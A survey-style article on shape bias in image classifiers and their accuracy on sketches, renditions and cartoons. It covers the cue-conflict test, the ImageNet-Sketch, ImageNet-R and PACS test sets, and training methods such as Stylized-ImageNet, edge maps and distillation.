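# Shape bias and the recognition of sketches, renditions and cartoons by image classifiers

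## How shape bias is measured, and what the sketch, rendition and cartoon test sets contain

Shape bias is the tendency of an image classifier to label an object by its shape rather than its surface texture. An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most of the classifiers in this literature learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They do well on new photographs of the same kind and much worse on drawings, paintings and cartoons of the same objects. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) found that ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that is the field's standard test model, correctly labelled 76% of ImageNet's validation photographs but only 24% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set with the same 1,000 classes. People, by contrast,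 recognise scenes from line drawings as quickly and accurately as from photographs, as Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues note in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020).

According to a popular explanation, classifiers trained on photographs do poorly on line drawings because they rely mainly on textures such as fur, feathers and bark. A photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, and a classifier can normally identify the cat from either, but a line drawing leaves out the fur. If this explanation is right, training a classifier to rely on shape should raise its accuracy on drawings.

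This works only if classifiers rely on texture and that reliance is what makes them fail on drawings. The second condition is much harder to establish, because drawings differ from photographs in several ways at once, and a network may do badly on any type of image missing from its training data, whichever cue it relies on.

### The cue-conflict test

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard test for reliance on texture. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, such as ResNet-50, slides small filters across an image and combines their outputs layer by layer. The paper defines a silhouette as only the outer boundary of an object, and shape more broadly as all the contours that describe the object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the boundary. It defines texture as a region whose statistics stay the same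 from place to place, such as elephant skin. Many bottles standing side by side also count as a texture, although one bottle does not.

Geirhos and colleagues first took 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as car, bear and bottle, and converted them to greyscale, black silhouettes and edge drawings. Networks and people recognised the greyscale versions about as well as the originals. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was larger still on edge drawings. This suggests that the networks rely on texture, but the researchers pointed out that the gap could also come from the change in image type. Silhouettes and edge drawings are very unlike the photographs in ImageNet, and CNNs tend to perform poorly after any large change in image statistics.

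To get round this, they used cue-conflict images, which keep the statistics of a natural picture but combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made these images by style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the local patterns of another. The 160 object pictures supplied the shapes, and 48 texture pictures, three per category, supplied the textures. All four networks in the experiment had classified every source picture correctly, so a wrong answer on a combined image could not come from a source picture that the network had never recognised. Each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape category with a texture category yielded five images, 1,280 in all. The analysis leaves out the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category, since they contain no conflict, and uses the remaining 1,200.

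Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 category icons, under instructions that favoured neither cue. The networks produced their usual predictions over 1,000 classes, which the researchers mapped onto the same 16 categories. An answer can match the shape, match the texture, or match neither. With S for the number of shape answers and T for the number of texture answers,

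shape bias = S / (S + T).

Suppose a network gives the shape category on 180 of the 1,200 images, the texture category on 620 and some other category on the remaining 400. Its shape bias is 180 / (180 + 620) = 0.225. The value would be 1 if every answer that matched either the shape or the texture matched the shape, and 0 if they all matched the texture.

The invented network's shape bias is close to that of real ones. Geirhos and colleagues found 22.1% for ResNet-50, and Gavrikov and Keuper later obtained 0.21 for the same architecture with its original training. Three older CNNs scored 17.2% (VGG-16), 31.2% (GoogLeNet) and 42.9% (AlexNet). Humans scored 95.9%, usually quoted as 0.96. When the researchers told a separate group of participants to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, that group still showed a substantial shape bias. The first half of the argument therefore seems well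 supported for ordinary ImageNet-trained CNNs, at least on images like these.

### What the score leaves out

The formula leaves out the 400 answers that matched neither cue. Suppose a second invented network gives the shape category on 90 images, the texture category on 10, and something else on the other 1,100. Its shape bias is 90 / 100 = 0.90, four times that of the first network, yet it named the shape half as often, on 7.5% of the images against 15%. A program that picks one of the 16 categories at random would, on average, name the shape 75 times and the texture 75 times. Its shape bias would be 0.5, more than twice the value for ResNet-50.

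Because the score depends on the ratio of shape answers to texture answers, a network can score high by losing the ability to use texture, without getting any better at using shape. This matters in practice because, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge, a substantial fraction of the cue-conflict images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), a comparison of human and network errors, also reports shape accuracy on these images, which is the share of answers that match the shape category. Shape accuracy cannot rise merely because texture answers have disappeared.

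Gavrikov and Keuper measured a real model with a high shape bias and poor accuracy. It is a ResNet-50 given adversarial training, in which the training images have small pixel changes chosen to cause mistakes. In the version trained with the largest changes, by one of their two measures of size, shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.72, while accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 76.15% to 54.53%. Accuracy on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch also fell, from 24.09% to 18.57%, although the higher shape bias alone would have suggested a rise.

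Other objections concern the images themselves. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) questions whether their shape and texture cues are valid, separable and balanced. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that measured shape bias rises in every model tested as the background texture becomes less salient.

### ImageNet-Sketch

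Most of the evidence on drawings comes from three collections, of which ImageNet-Sketch is the simplest. Wang, Ge and colleagues built it to test models trained on ImageNet, and described it in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019). For each of the 1,000 classes, they searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, restricted the search to the black-and-white colour scheme, and took 100 results. They then deleted by hand the irrelevant pictures and those of a similar but different class. If fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies. They aimed for 50 images per class, or 50,000 in total, but the released set has 50,889.

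A model trains only on ImageNet photographs, then labels each sketch with one of the 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 labels 24% of the sketches correctly, well above the 0.1% expected by chance, so it extracts some information from the drawings.

These images keep the outline and usually many inner contours, such as the plates of a turtle's shell. Proportions are mostly realistic, although the images were not selected for this. The images have no colour and little texture, but the search filter removes only hue, not shades of grey, so a carefully shaded pencil drawing can still show some fur or wood grain.

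Sketches also retain another kind of local cue. Wang and colleagues list sketches in which AlexNet labelled a stethoscope as a hook, a tricycle as a safety pin and an Afghan hound as a mop. They suspect that the network was responding to a small part of each picture. In the first two cases, that part would be a curve or a piece of frame. This is a local cue but hardly texture, so a shape-versus-texture score has no obvious way to account for it.

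ImageNet contains many near-identical classes, such as Norwich terriers and Norfolk terriers, and Hendrycks and colleagues considered renditions of those two hard for human annotators to tell apart. Some errors on ImageNet-Sketch must come from drawings with too little detail to identify the breed, and increasing a model's shape bias would not fix those errors.

### ImageNet-R

The "R" in ImageNet-R stands for renditions, which are depictions of an object other than ordinary photographs. ImageNet's original instructions told annotators to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues collected what those instructions had excluded, mainly by searching Flickr for class names paired with words such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "sculpture", "tattoo", "toy" and "video game". Annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk picked out the images that matched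 the class, and graduate students then checked the labels and removed images with more than one label.

ImageNet-R has 30,000 images in 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers chose classes with plenty of renditions (strawberries were easier to find than radiators) and classes different enough that confusing them would be a serious mistake. This removes most of the need to tell similar classes apart, such as breeds of terrier. To measure the drop in accuracy fairly, they compared each model's error rate on ImageNet-R with its error rate on ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. ResNet-50 had an error rate of 7.9% on the photographs and 63.9% on the renditions.

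ImageNet-R also includes an existing collection of line drawings, with mirrored duplicates, pitch-black images and a wrongly collected "pirate ship" class removed. That collection appears to be ImageNet-Sketch, which Wang and colleagues had enlarged with flipped copies. If so, the two test sets overlap, and gains on both are somewhat weaker evidence for a method than gains on two independent tests would be.

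ImageNet-R contains images that test the texture explanation in different ways. Its drawings and cartoons have little texture, while its embroidery, plush toys and sculptures replace the object's natural texture with thread, pile, and stone or bronze. For a classifier that relies on texture, a marble dog is closer to a cue-conflict image than to a line drawing, because its surface lacks a dog's texture and may also be evidence for something else. Many of these objects also keep their colours, and toys often have heads and eyes of the wrong size.

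For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) sorted images by hand into natural images and renditions. They counted an image as natural if it preserved fine-grained texture and as a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified. They marked 119 of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R as ambiguous, compared with 14 of 1,000 from ImageNet-Sketch. They used this label, as defined in their handbook, for cases such as a sculpture among real objects or a tattoo with the hand clearly visible. Both sets also contain a few plain photographs, 22 per 1,000 in ImageNet-R and 49 per 1,000 in ImageNet-Sketch.

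### PACS

PACS is an older, smaller dataset named after its four domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, assembled it from Google Images and three research collections: Caltech256 for photographs, TU-Berlin for sketches, and Sketchy for both. They kept the seven classes the sources shared: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. The dataset has 9,991 images, with more than 1,500 in each domain according to *Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters* (2023).

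The benchmark tests domain generalization, which is how well a model classifies images from a domain it wasn't trained on. A model trains on three of the four domains, using 90% of their images for fitting and 10% for validation, and then labels every image in the fourth. Researchers repeat this with each domain held out in turn and usually report the four accuracies and their average. Li and colleagues found that accuracy was on average 20.2 percentage points lower in this setting than when models were trained and tested on the same domain. On VLCS, an earlier benchmark made only of photographs, the drop was 10.0 points.

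Two features of this protocol make PACS results hard to compare with those from ImageNet-Sketch. First, when sketches are the test domain, the model has already trained on cartoons and paintings, where flat colour, drawn outlines and missing texture already appear. Second, the networks are pretrained. Li and colleagues started with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, so the model had learned from photographs even in the run that held photographs out.

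The sketches in PACS are its most abstract images, keeping only an outline and a few inner lines. Wang and colleagues point out that they are also the only domain without colour. A model trained on the other three domains can learn to use colour, which is then missing when it is tested on sketches. Cartoons keep colour, usually in flat areas, but distort proportions, with enlarged heads and shortened legs. An elephant's outline in a cartoon may therefore be quite unlike its outline in a photograph, and a classifier that relied on exact photographic shape could fail for reasons unrelated to texture. Paintings differ least from photographs. Their outlines, inner contours and colours mostly survive, while brushwork overlays or replaces the natural surface.

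| Images | Outline | Inner contours | Colour | Proportions | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | kept | mostly kept | removed | mostly kept | mostly removed, some shading |
| ImageNet-R, drawings and paintings | kept | mostly kept | varies | varies | simplified or removed |
| ImageNet-R, toys, embroidery, sculpture | kept, often simplified | simplified | varies | often altered in toys | replaced by that of the material |
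| PACS art painting | kept | mostly kept | mostly kept | mostly kept | overlaid with brushwork |
| PACS cartoon | kept but altered | simplified | kept, often flat | distorted | flattened |
| PACS sketch | kept | few | removed | loosely kept | removed |

None of the collectors controlled these properties one at a time, so individual images depart from the pattern, and a drop in accuracy on any of the sets has several possible causes. Loss of colour is perhaps the easiest to discount for ImageNet-trained networks, because they did well on greyscale pictures in the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues. That result still calls for some caution, because the experiments used 16 broad categories and the researchers had picked pictures that the networks already classified correctly in colour.

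### Effective robustness

Comparing two models on drawings is also difficult because a better classifier tends to do better on all kinds of images. Hendrycks and colleagues found that ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, had an error of 58.7% on ImageNet-R, compared with 63.9% for ResNet-50, though nobody had tried to change how it used shape or texture. If the deeper network had also undergone some shape-based training, researchers could easily have credited the whole improvement to that training.

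Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a correction. In their example, model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, whose images differ systematically from the training images. Model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, while A's fell by only 5. Judging which is more robust requires knowing what a normal model with each standard accuracy would score on the shifted set.

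Write acc₁(f) for the accuracy of model f on the standard test set, acc₂(f) for its accuracy on the shifted set, and β(x) for the shifted accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. Effective robustness is then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Taori and colleagues estimated β from 78 ImageNet models that had no special robustness training. They rescaled standard and shifted accuracy with the logit function, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and fitted a straight line. Suppose the line predicts shifted accuracy of 70% for model A, which has 80% standard accuracy, and 79% for model B, which has 90%. Model A's effective robustness is then 75 − 70 = +5 points, and model B's is 76 − 79 = −3 points. An ordinary model falls on the line, so its effective robustness is zero, however accurate it is.

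Effective robustness can be misleading on its own, as they also point out. A training method could lower accuracy on both test sets and still leave a model above the line, because the line predicts low shifted accuracy for a weak model. They therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when the same model receives the new training, and say that both should be positive. For example, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a relative robustness on ImageNet-Sketch of 18.57 − 24.09, or about −5.5 points. Its effective robustness might still be positive, because its accuracy on photographs fell so far that the line would predict low accuracy on sketches.

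Taori and colleagues did not apply any of this to drawings; their seven natural shifts consist of photographs and video frames. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later applied it to ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, using ImageNet-trained ResNets as the ordinary models. The extension is reasonable, but it depends on the choice of those models, and Taori and colleagues had warned that on other shifts the baseline may follow a different trend or depend on architecture. They had also chosen test sets whose labels people had checked thoroughly, so that an ideal classifier should show no substantial gap between the standard and the shifted set. That is much less certain for ImageNet-Sketch, whose 1,000 classes of black-and-white sketches include terrier breeds that may be hard to tell apart. Part of ResNet-50's 52-point drop may therefore be unavoidable for any classifier.

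## Experiments that train on repainted photographs, edge maps and line drawings

If classifiers fail on drawings because they rely on texture, a network trained without useful texture should do better. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of the ImageNet training set in which each photograph keeps its label and the shapes of its objects but takes on the colours and brushwork of a randomly chosen painting.

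### How style transfer removes the texture clue

The researchers made the images with AdaIN (adaptive instance normalization), a fast style-transfer algorithm. A pretrained network first turns the photograph and the painting into feature maps. Each map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one local pattern, such as a diagonal stripe or a patch of orange, appears at each position. For every pattern, AdaIN then adjusts the photograph's map so that its mean and standard deviation match those of the painting's map. With x for the photograph's values, y for the painting's, and μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation over all positions,

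AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y).

A decoder network then turns the adjusted maps back into a picture.

The mean and standard deviation of a map describe how much of a pattern the picture contains but not where it lies, so they capture texture rather than shape. The formula replaces both with the painting's values but keeps the map's arrangement of high and low values, so a lemur's outline stays in place while brushstrokes cover its fur.

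Geirhos and colleagues applied this process once, at full strength, to every ImageNet photograph, picking a painting at random for each from a collection of 79,434. Because the choice of painting doesn't depend on the class, a network gains nothing by associating a kind of brushwork with a class such as "lemur".

BagNets provided a check that Stylized-ImageNet had removed texture as a clue to an image's class. They are variants of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of an image and ignore how the patches fit together. A BagNet with patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right class among its five best guesses for 70.0% of images when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but for 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. The full ResNet-50's accuracy on the same measure fell much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%.

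Stylized-ImageNet does not require a network to use an object's whole outline. A BagNet with 33 × 33 patches still reached 48.9% accuracy, although each patch covers only about 2% of the picture. An eye or part of a wheel fits in one patch, so a network can apparently classify many of the images by recognising parts of objects.

### Results on drawings and renditions

Geirhos and colleagues trained three versions of ResNet-50: one on stylized images only, one on stylized and ordinary images together, and one that began as a copy of the mixed version and was then fine-tuned, or trained further, on ordinary ImageNet alone. Even the stylized-only version started from a network already trained on ImageNet photographs, because the researchers got better results that way.

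Gavrikov and Keuper later measured all three on drawings and renditions:

| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.15% | 36.16% | 24.09% | 0.21 |
| Stylized only | 60.18% | 40.17% | 30.09% | 0.81 |
| Stylized and ordinary | 74.59% | 41.55% | 29.70% | 0.33 |
| Stylized and ordinary, then fine-tuned on ordinary | 76.72% | 38.93% | 26.92% | 0.20 |

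Training on stylized images alone raises accuracy by 6.0 points on sketches but lowers it by 16 points on photographs. Training on the mixture keeps nearly all of the gain on sketches, loses only 1.6 points on photographs, and gives the best result on ImageNet-R. But 6 points is only about 12% of the ordinary network's 52-point drop from photographs to sketches.

The gains do not follow shape bias. Fine-tuning lowers the mixed network's shape bias from 0.33 to 0.20, slightly below that of the ordinary network, yet the mixed network keeps about half of its gain over the ordinary one (2.8 of 5.6 points on sketches and 2.8 of 5.4 on ImageNet-R). The stylized-only network has a far higher shape bias than the mixed one, 0.81 against 0.33, but is only 0.4 points better on sketches and is 1.4 points worse on ImageNet-R.

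This is some evidence against the idea that shape bias produces the gains, but it does not refute it. The stylized-only network is a much weaker classifier in general, which could hide a benefit from using shape. There is also only one network per training recipe, so small differences between networks may be due to chance.

### Familiarity as a rival explanation

The styles in Stylized-ImageNet come from paintings, and ImageNet-R contains paintings. Training a network on more than a million painted-looking images may improve its accuracy on renditions simply because the renditions resemble the training images, whichever cue the network uses to classify them. Geirhos and colleagues' concern about unfamiliar test images applies to training too. If unfamiliarity lowers accuracy, training on images that look more like the test images should raise it, even if the network's use of shape stays the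 same.

This explanation is less obvious for ImageNet-Sketch, since a photograph covered in coloured brushwork looks little like a pencil drawing. But a collection of 79,434 artworks probably includes some drawings and prints, and AdaIN replaces an object's colours as well as its texture. Training on the resulting images could prepare a network for pictures with the wrong colours or none.

The shape-bias score cannot be used to choose between the two explanations, because training on drawings can itself raise the score. *Learning Dense Correspondences between Photos and Sketches* (2023) reports an experiment with contrastive learning, a method that trains a network to give matching images similar internal descriptions. A ResNet-18 trained to match photographs with people's sketches of them had a shape bias of 46%, compared with 29% for the same architecture after contrastive learning on ImageNet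 photographs and 20% after ordinary ImageNet classification. Familiarity with drawings may not explain the whole increase, since the matching task may itself encourage the network to use shape. Still, a high shape bias and good accuracy on drawings could both result from having seen drawings.

### Edge maps in place of sketches

An edge map marks the places in a photograph where brightness changes sharply and leaves the rest blank. It looks much more like a sketch than a stylized photograph does, and some researchers have used edge maps for that reason. In *Edge Augmentation for Large-Scale Sketch Recognition without Sketches*, Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2022) looked for a way to transform photographs so that they statistically resemble sketches. Their aim was to train sketch classifiers without collecting sketches, which is slow. The drawings for the 125 categories of the Sketchy dataset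 took 3,921 hours.

Their program picks one of three edge detectors at random for each photograph, rotates and crops the result slightly, and thins each edge to a narrow line. It then converts the lines to pure black and white, using a threshold method picked at random from five, and deletes fragments of fewer than 10 pixels. Because of the random choices, the same photograph can yield drawings with different amounts of detail. The test sketches are also thinned.

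The improvements are far larger than those from Stylized-ImageNet. A ResNet-18 trained only on the photographs in PACS labelled 32.6% of the PACS sketches correctly. With edge maps of the same photographs, it labelled 70.6% correctly. On Sketchy, a ResNet-101's accuracy rose from 11.4% to 49.7%.

One of the additional experiments on Sketchy shows how much appearance matters. With a single edge detector and no conversion to black and white, the network reached 40.2% when the training edges were thinned. Without thinning it reached 5.9%, worse than with training on plain photographs. Thick, soft edges follow the same contours as thin ones, so the network could have learned the objects' shapes from either. The thin edges worked better because they looked like the lines in the test sketches.

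Efthymiadis and colleagues also assembled Im4Sketch, a larger benchmark with 874 training categories. They merged classes that people would draw in the same way, including 121 dog breeds, so models don't have to tell one breed from another in a sketch. Training on edge maps raised accuracy on the test sketches from 5.3% to 11.3%, but the gain varied widely by type of sketch. Accuracy rose from 3.9% to 26.0% on the fairly careful drawings from Sketchy, but only from 3.9% to 5.2% on quick doodles, which make up almost two thirds of the test set. Edge maps imitate doodles poorly because they trace an object's real contours, which doodles distort. Doodles also contain less information, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

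### Edge maps laid over shuffled photographs

Tripathi, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Edges to Shapes to Concepts*, used edge maps to make networks more sensitive to shape in general, and tried to stop them from merely detecting lines. Their method, ELEAS, takes the edge map s of one training photograph and a second photograph t whose patches it has shuffled. It blends them into

λt + (1 − λ)s,

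where λ is a random number that averages 0.8. The blended image has the label of the edge map, which on average contributes only a fifth of the picture. The shuffled photograph supplies plenty of edges too, but they no longer form an object, so the network has to work out which edges belong together. Half of each training batch consists of these blends and half of ordinary photographs.

For ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 29.7% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 36.2% to 41.7% on ImageNet-R. These gains are about as large as those from mixing in stylized images. Accuracy on photographs also rose, from 76.4% to 77.1%. Shape bias rose only slightly, from 19.8% to 23.5%.

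Some of the gain on sketches could come from better classification overall. The ordinary networks in the same experiments allow a rough estimate of how much. ResNet-101 beats ResNet-50 by 1.6 points on photographs and 3.6 on sketches. At that rate, ELEAS's extra 0.7 points on photographs would account for about 1.6 points of its 6.2-point gain on sketches. The fine-tuned Stylized-ImageNet network gained 0.6 points on photographs, which could explain a larger share of its improvement on sketches, more than one point out of 2.8.

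Tripathi and colleagues also tested silhouettes and edge drawings from 16 broad categories. Silhouettes are useful here because they keep the outline but look nothing like an edge map.

| Network | Edge drawings, ordinary → ELEAS | Silhouettes, ordinary → ELEAS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.8% → 35.6% | 54.4% → 54.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 23.9% → 45.0% | 49.4% → 61.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 20.6% → 41.9% | 56.3% → 56.9% |

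All three networks improved by more than 20 points on edge drawings, but only ResNet-101 improved noticeably on silhouettes. If the training had taught the networks to rely on overall shape, all three should have improved on silhouettes. The gains of ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, at least, look more like the result of practice with lines. A possible intermediate explanation is that the networks learned to use the contours inside an object, which edge drawings and sketches have but silhouettes lack.

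Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another, gained less on sketches. The smallest went from 33.2% to 34.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, although it gained 8.6 points on ImageNet-R. The researchers only fine-tuned these models from pretrained versions, so the results are not directly comparable with the ResNets'.

### Line drawings before photographs

A network can learn from drawings first and then from photographs, instead of from a mix of the two. Li, Liu and Lee (2025) tried this in *Learning More by Seeing Less* on STL-10, a small dataset with ten classes. They used a neural network to convert the training photographs into clean line drawings, trained a ResNet-18 on the drawings, and then trained it on the original colour photographs.

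| Order of training | Colour photographs | Line drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 68.79% | 16.67% |
| Line drawings only | 10.67% | 62.62% |
| Line drawings, then photographs | 73.58% | 29.53% |
| Photographs, then line drawings | 13.43% | 66.92% |

Training first on line drawings improved the network's recognition of both photographs and drawings, and shifted its answers on cue-conflict images towards shape. Familiarity with drawings cannot directly explain the improvement on photographs. Part of it may come from extra training, because the network trained in two stages instead of one. In a larger experiment on ImageNet, with a different network, the improvement on photographs was about one point.

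The gain on drawings is weaker evidence. The test drawings, like the training drawings, were machine conversions of photographs rather than drawn by hand, so the two sets shared a style. The network also lost most of what it had learned about drawings during the second stage, when its accuracy on them fell from 62.62% to 29.53%. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on the Stylized-ImageNet network.

After training on line drawings only (second row), the network recognised 63% of new drawings but did barely better on photographs than the 10% expected by chance. The photographs contain the same contours, along with colour and texture. If the network had learned shape independently of image type, it should have recognised more of them. It seems to have learned shape as it appears in one style of drawing.

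### Learning from an edge-trained teacher

One way to avoid this problem is to teach a network what another network has learned from edges, without showing it any edge images. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, did this by distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the predictions of a "teacher". One teacher learned from edge maps of ImageNet photographs, made with the Canny edge detector. Another learned from recordings by an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness and therefore responds mainly to edges. Each student, a ResNet-34, was shown only the original colour photographs. It learned partly from the correct labels and partly from the probabilities its teacher assigned to each class when given the edge version of the same picture.

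For comparison, the researchers also trained the same architecture in several other ways, including on a mixture of stylized and ordinary images:

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 23.7% | 0.212 |
| Teacher trained on ordinary photographs | 74.7% | 24.4% | 0.214 |
| Teacher trained on Canny edge maps | 71.1% | 27.9% | 0.270 |
| Teacher trained on event-camera recordings | 69.7% | 28.1% | 0.375 |
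| Stylized and ordinary images | 72.2% | 30.8% | 0.428 |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 21.3% | 0.572 |

Both edge-based teachers raised their student's accuracy on sketches by more than 4 points, while a teacher trained on ordinary photographs added less than 1, so distillation alone does not explain the gain. Direct familiarity does not explain it either, because neither student had received an edge map or a sketch as input. These results are better evidence than the earlier experiments that a network can learn something from edges that helps it recognize sketches. The effect may be smaller for well-trained networks, since the gain shrank from 4.4 points to 2.0 when Kihara and colleagues repeated the event-camera experiment with a longer and stronger training recipe.

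The shape-bias score again did not predict the results. The two edge-taught students did almost equally well on sketches, although one had a shape bias of 0.270 and the other 0.375. Adversarial training raised shape bias but lowered accuracy on sketches, as it did in the measurements by Gavrikov and Keuper.

The same experiments make it unlikely that stylized images help mainly by teaching networks to do without colour. The network trained with stylized images and the ordinary one both scored about 62.5% on greyscale photographs. A student network whose teacher had learned from greyscale photographs reached 69.5% on them, but only 25.6% on ImageNet-Sketch. Learning to do without colour therefore seems to help only a little with sketches.

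Stylized training also helped with images that look nothing like paintings. On Canny edge maps of ImageNet photographs, the network trained with stylized images scored 25.8%, compared with 10.8% for the ordinary network. Greater use of contours can explain this gain more easily than familiarity with brushwork. On silhouettes, the score rose only from 3.3% to 5.4%. A silhouette often has too little detail to identify one of 1,000 classes, so this low score is less informative than the results on 16 categories.

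Kihara and colleagues and Tripathi and colleagues both object that the cue-conflict test favours networks trained on stylized images, because the test images were also made with style transfer. Geirhos and colleagues had partly anticipated this by using a different algorithm for the test images and taking the textures from photographs instead of paintings. They also ran a check without style transfer, in which they filled silhouettes of one class with the texture of another. The network trained only on stylized images still chose the shape more often than the ordinary network did, but they found these results harder to interpret because a filled silhouette separates shape from texture less cleanly. The objection probably casts more doubt on the size of the 0.81 score than on the shift towards shape.

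### A control that would separate the two explanations

Stylized-ImageNet stops texture from indicating the class and also makes the images look like art. A proper control would make each change separately.

One group of networks would train on images that still look like photographs but whose texture is useless for classification. Another would train on images that look like paintings but whose texture is still useful, such as photographs put through a painting filter light enough to leave fur recognisable as fur. Researchers could use BagNets to check that the manipulation had worked, since these networks should fail on the first set of images and succeed on the second. Two more groups would train on ordinary ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet, and every group would get the same number of images and the same amount of training. The photograph-like images should produce most of the gains on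 drawings if those gains come from reliance on shape, whereas the painting-like images should produce most of them if they come from familiarity with images that don't look like photographs.

A simpler control for edge maps would be to cut them into patches and shuffle the patches, which keeps the look of the lines but destroys the object's overall shape. If training on the shuffled maps still improved recognition of sketches, the improvement could not come from overall shape, though it could come from small parts that fit within a patch.

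Comparing accuracy across the types of rendition in ImageNet-R could test, without new training, whether a model's gains come from familiarity with paintings or from reliance on shape. Familiarity with paintings should help most on painted renditions and much less on sculptures, toys and embroidery, while reliance on shape should help on all of them. Gavrikov and Keuper's overall accuracies can't distinguish the two because they combine all the types.

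None of these experiments includes the full comparison. The closest result in Gavrikov and Keuper's data comes from a ResNet-50 trained on photographs with textures taken from other photographs rather than from paintings. It reached 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, and its gain was about two thirds of the gain from mixing in Stylized-ImageNet.

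## Experiments that suppress texture without imitating drawings

Style transfer can take its new textures from other photographs instead of paintings, which avoids making the images look like art. Li, Yu and colleagues did this in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020), using AdaIN, the algorithm used to make Stylized-ImageNet. They paired ImageNet photographs at random and combined the shapes in one with the texture of the other, producing, for instance, a chimpanzee with the surface of a lemon. They ran the transfer at half strength and generated new combinations throughout training.

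Such an image has two possible labels. With y_s for the label of the photograph that supplied the shape and y_t for the label of the one that supplied the texture, the network trains on the label

γ · y_s + (1 − γ) · y_t.

If γ is 1, the example counts as a chimpanzee, and if γ is 0, it counts as a lemon. At 0.8, the value the researchers preferred, it counts as 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. They trained a ResNet-50 with each of these values, always adding the original photographs with their usual labels. Gavrikov and Keuper later measured all three networks:

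| Label of the swapped images | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swapped images | 76.15% | 36.16% | 24.09% | 0.21 |
| Shape | 76.21% | 40.64% | 27.92% | 0.28 |
| Texture | 75.27% | 36.76% | 24.28% | 0.20 |
| 80% shape, 20% texture | 76.89% | 40.77% | 28.42% | 0.26 |

This experiment controls for familiarity better than any of those with paintings or edge maps, because the three networks trained on the same kind of odd-looking pictures and differed only in the labels. If training on odd-looking pictures were enough to improve recognition of drawings, the texture-labelled network should have improved too, but it gained only 0.2 points on sketches, while the shape-labelled network gained 3.8.

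The control has two weaknesses. First, texture labels may have taught the network to neglect shape, which would hide a benefit from familiarity. The labels did change what it learned. After its last layer was retrained, it recognised 79.2% of a set of material photographs, compared with 74.6% for the ordinary network. But its shape bias hardly fell, so a large loss of shape information seems unlikely. Second, the networks normalised swapped and ordinary images separately in their internal layers and used the settings for ordinary images at test time, which may have limited how much familiarity could help.

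### Penalizing predictions from small patches

Wang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-Sketch, left the photographs unchanged and tried to stop the network from identifying the class from small patches. The first layer of a CNN turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers. The researchers attached a simple side classifier that uses these numbers to guess the object's class from one patch at a time. It does well when a patch of fur or feathers is enough to identify the class.

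The side classifier adjusts its weights to reduce its own errors. Meanwhile, the first layer adjusts to increase those errors, and the whole network adjusts to reduce the errors of the main classifier at the top. With L for the main classifier's loss (a measure of its error), ℓᵢⱼ for the side classifier's loss on the patch at position (i, j), and n for the number of patches, the network minimizes

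L − (λ / n) · Σ ℓᵢⱼ,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If this works, no patch identifies the class by itself, and the later layers have to combine information from several patches.

Wang and colleagues took an AlexNet already trained on ImageNet and trained it with the penalty for five more passes through the same photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 12.04% to 13.06%. The retrained network recognised 1,617 sketches that the original had missed, but misclassified 1,098 that the original had got right. Its new mistakes included labelling keyboards with missing keys as crossword puzzles.

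Larger patches, a more powerful side classifier and a penalty on the second layer all gave slightly smaller gains. Extra data augmentation (random changes to the training images) raised accuracy further, to 14.94%, adding more than the penalty had. This augmentation was probably the same as in the PACS experiments, where it included turning patches of the image grey.

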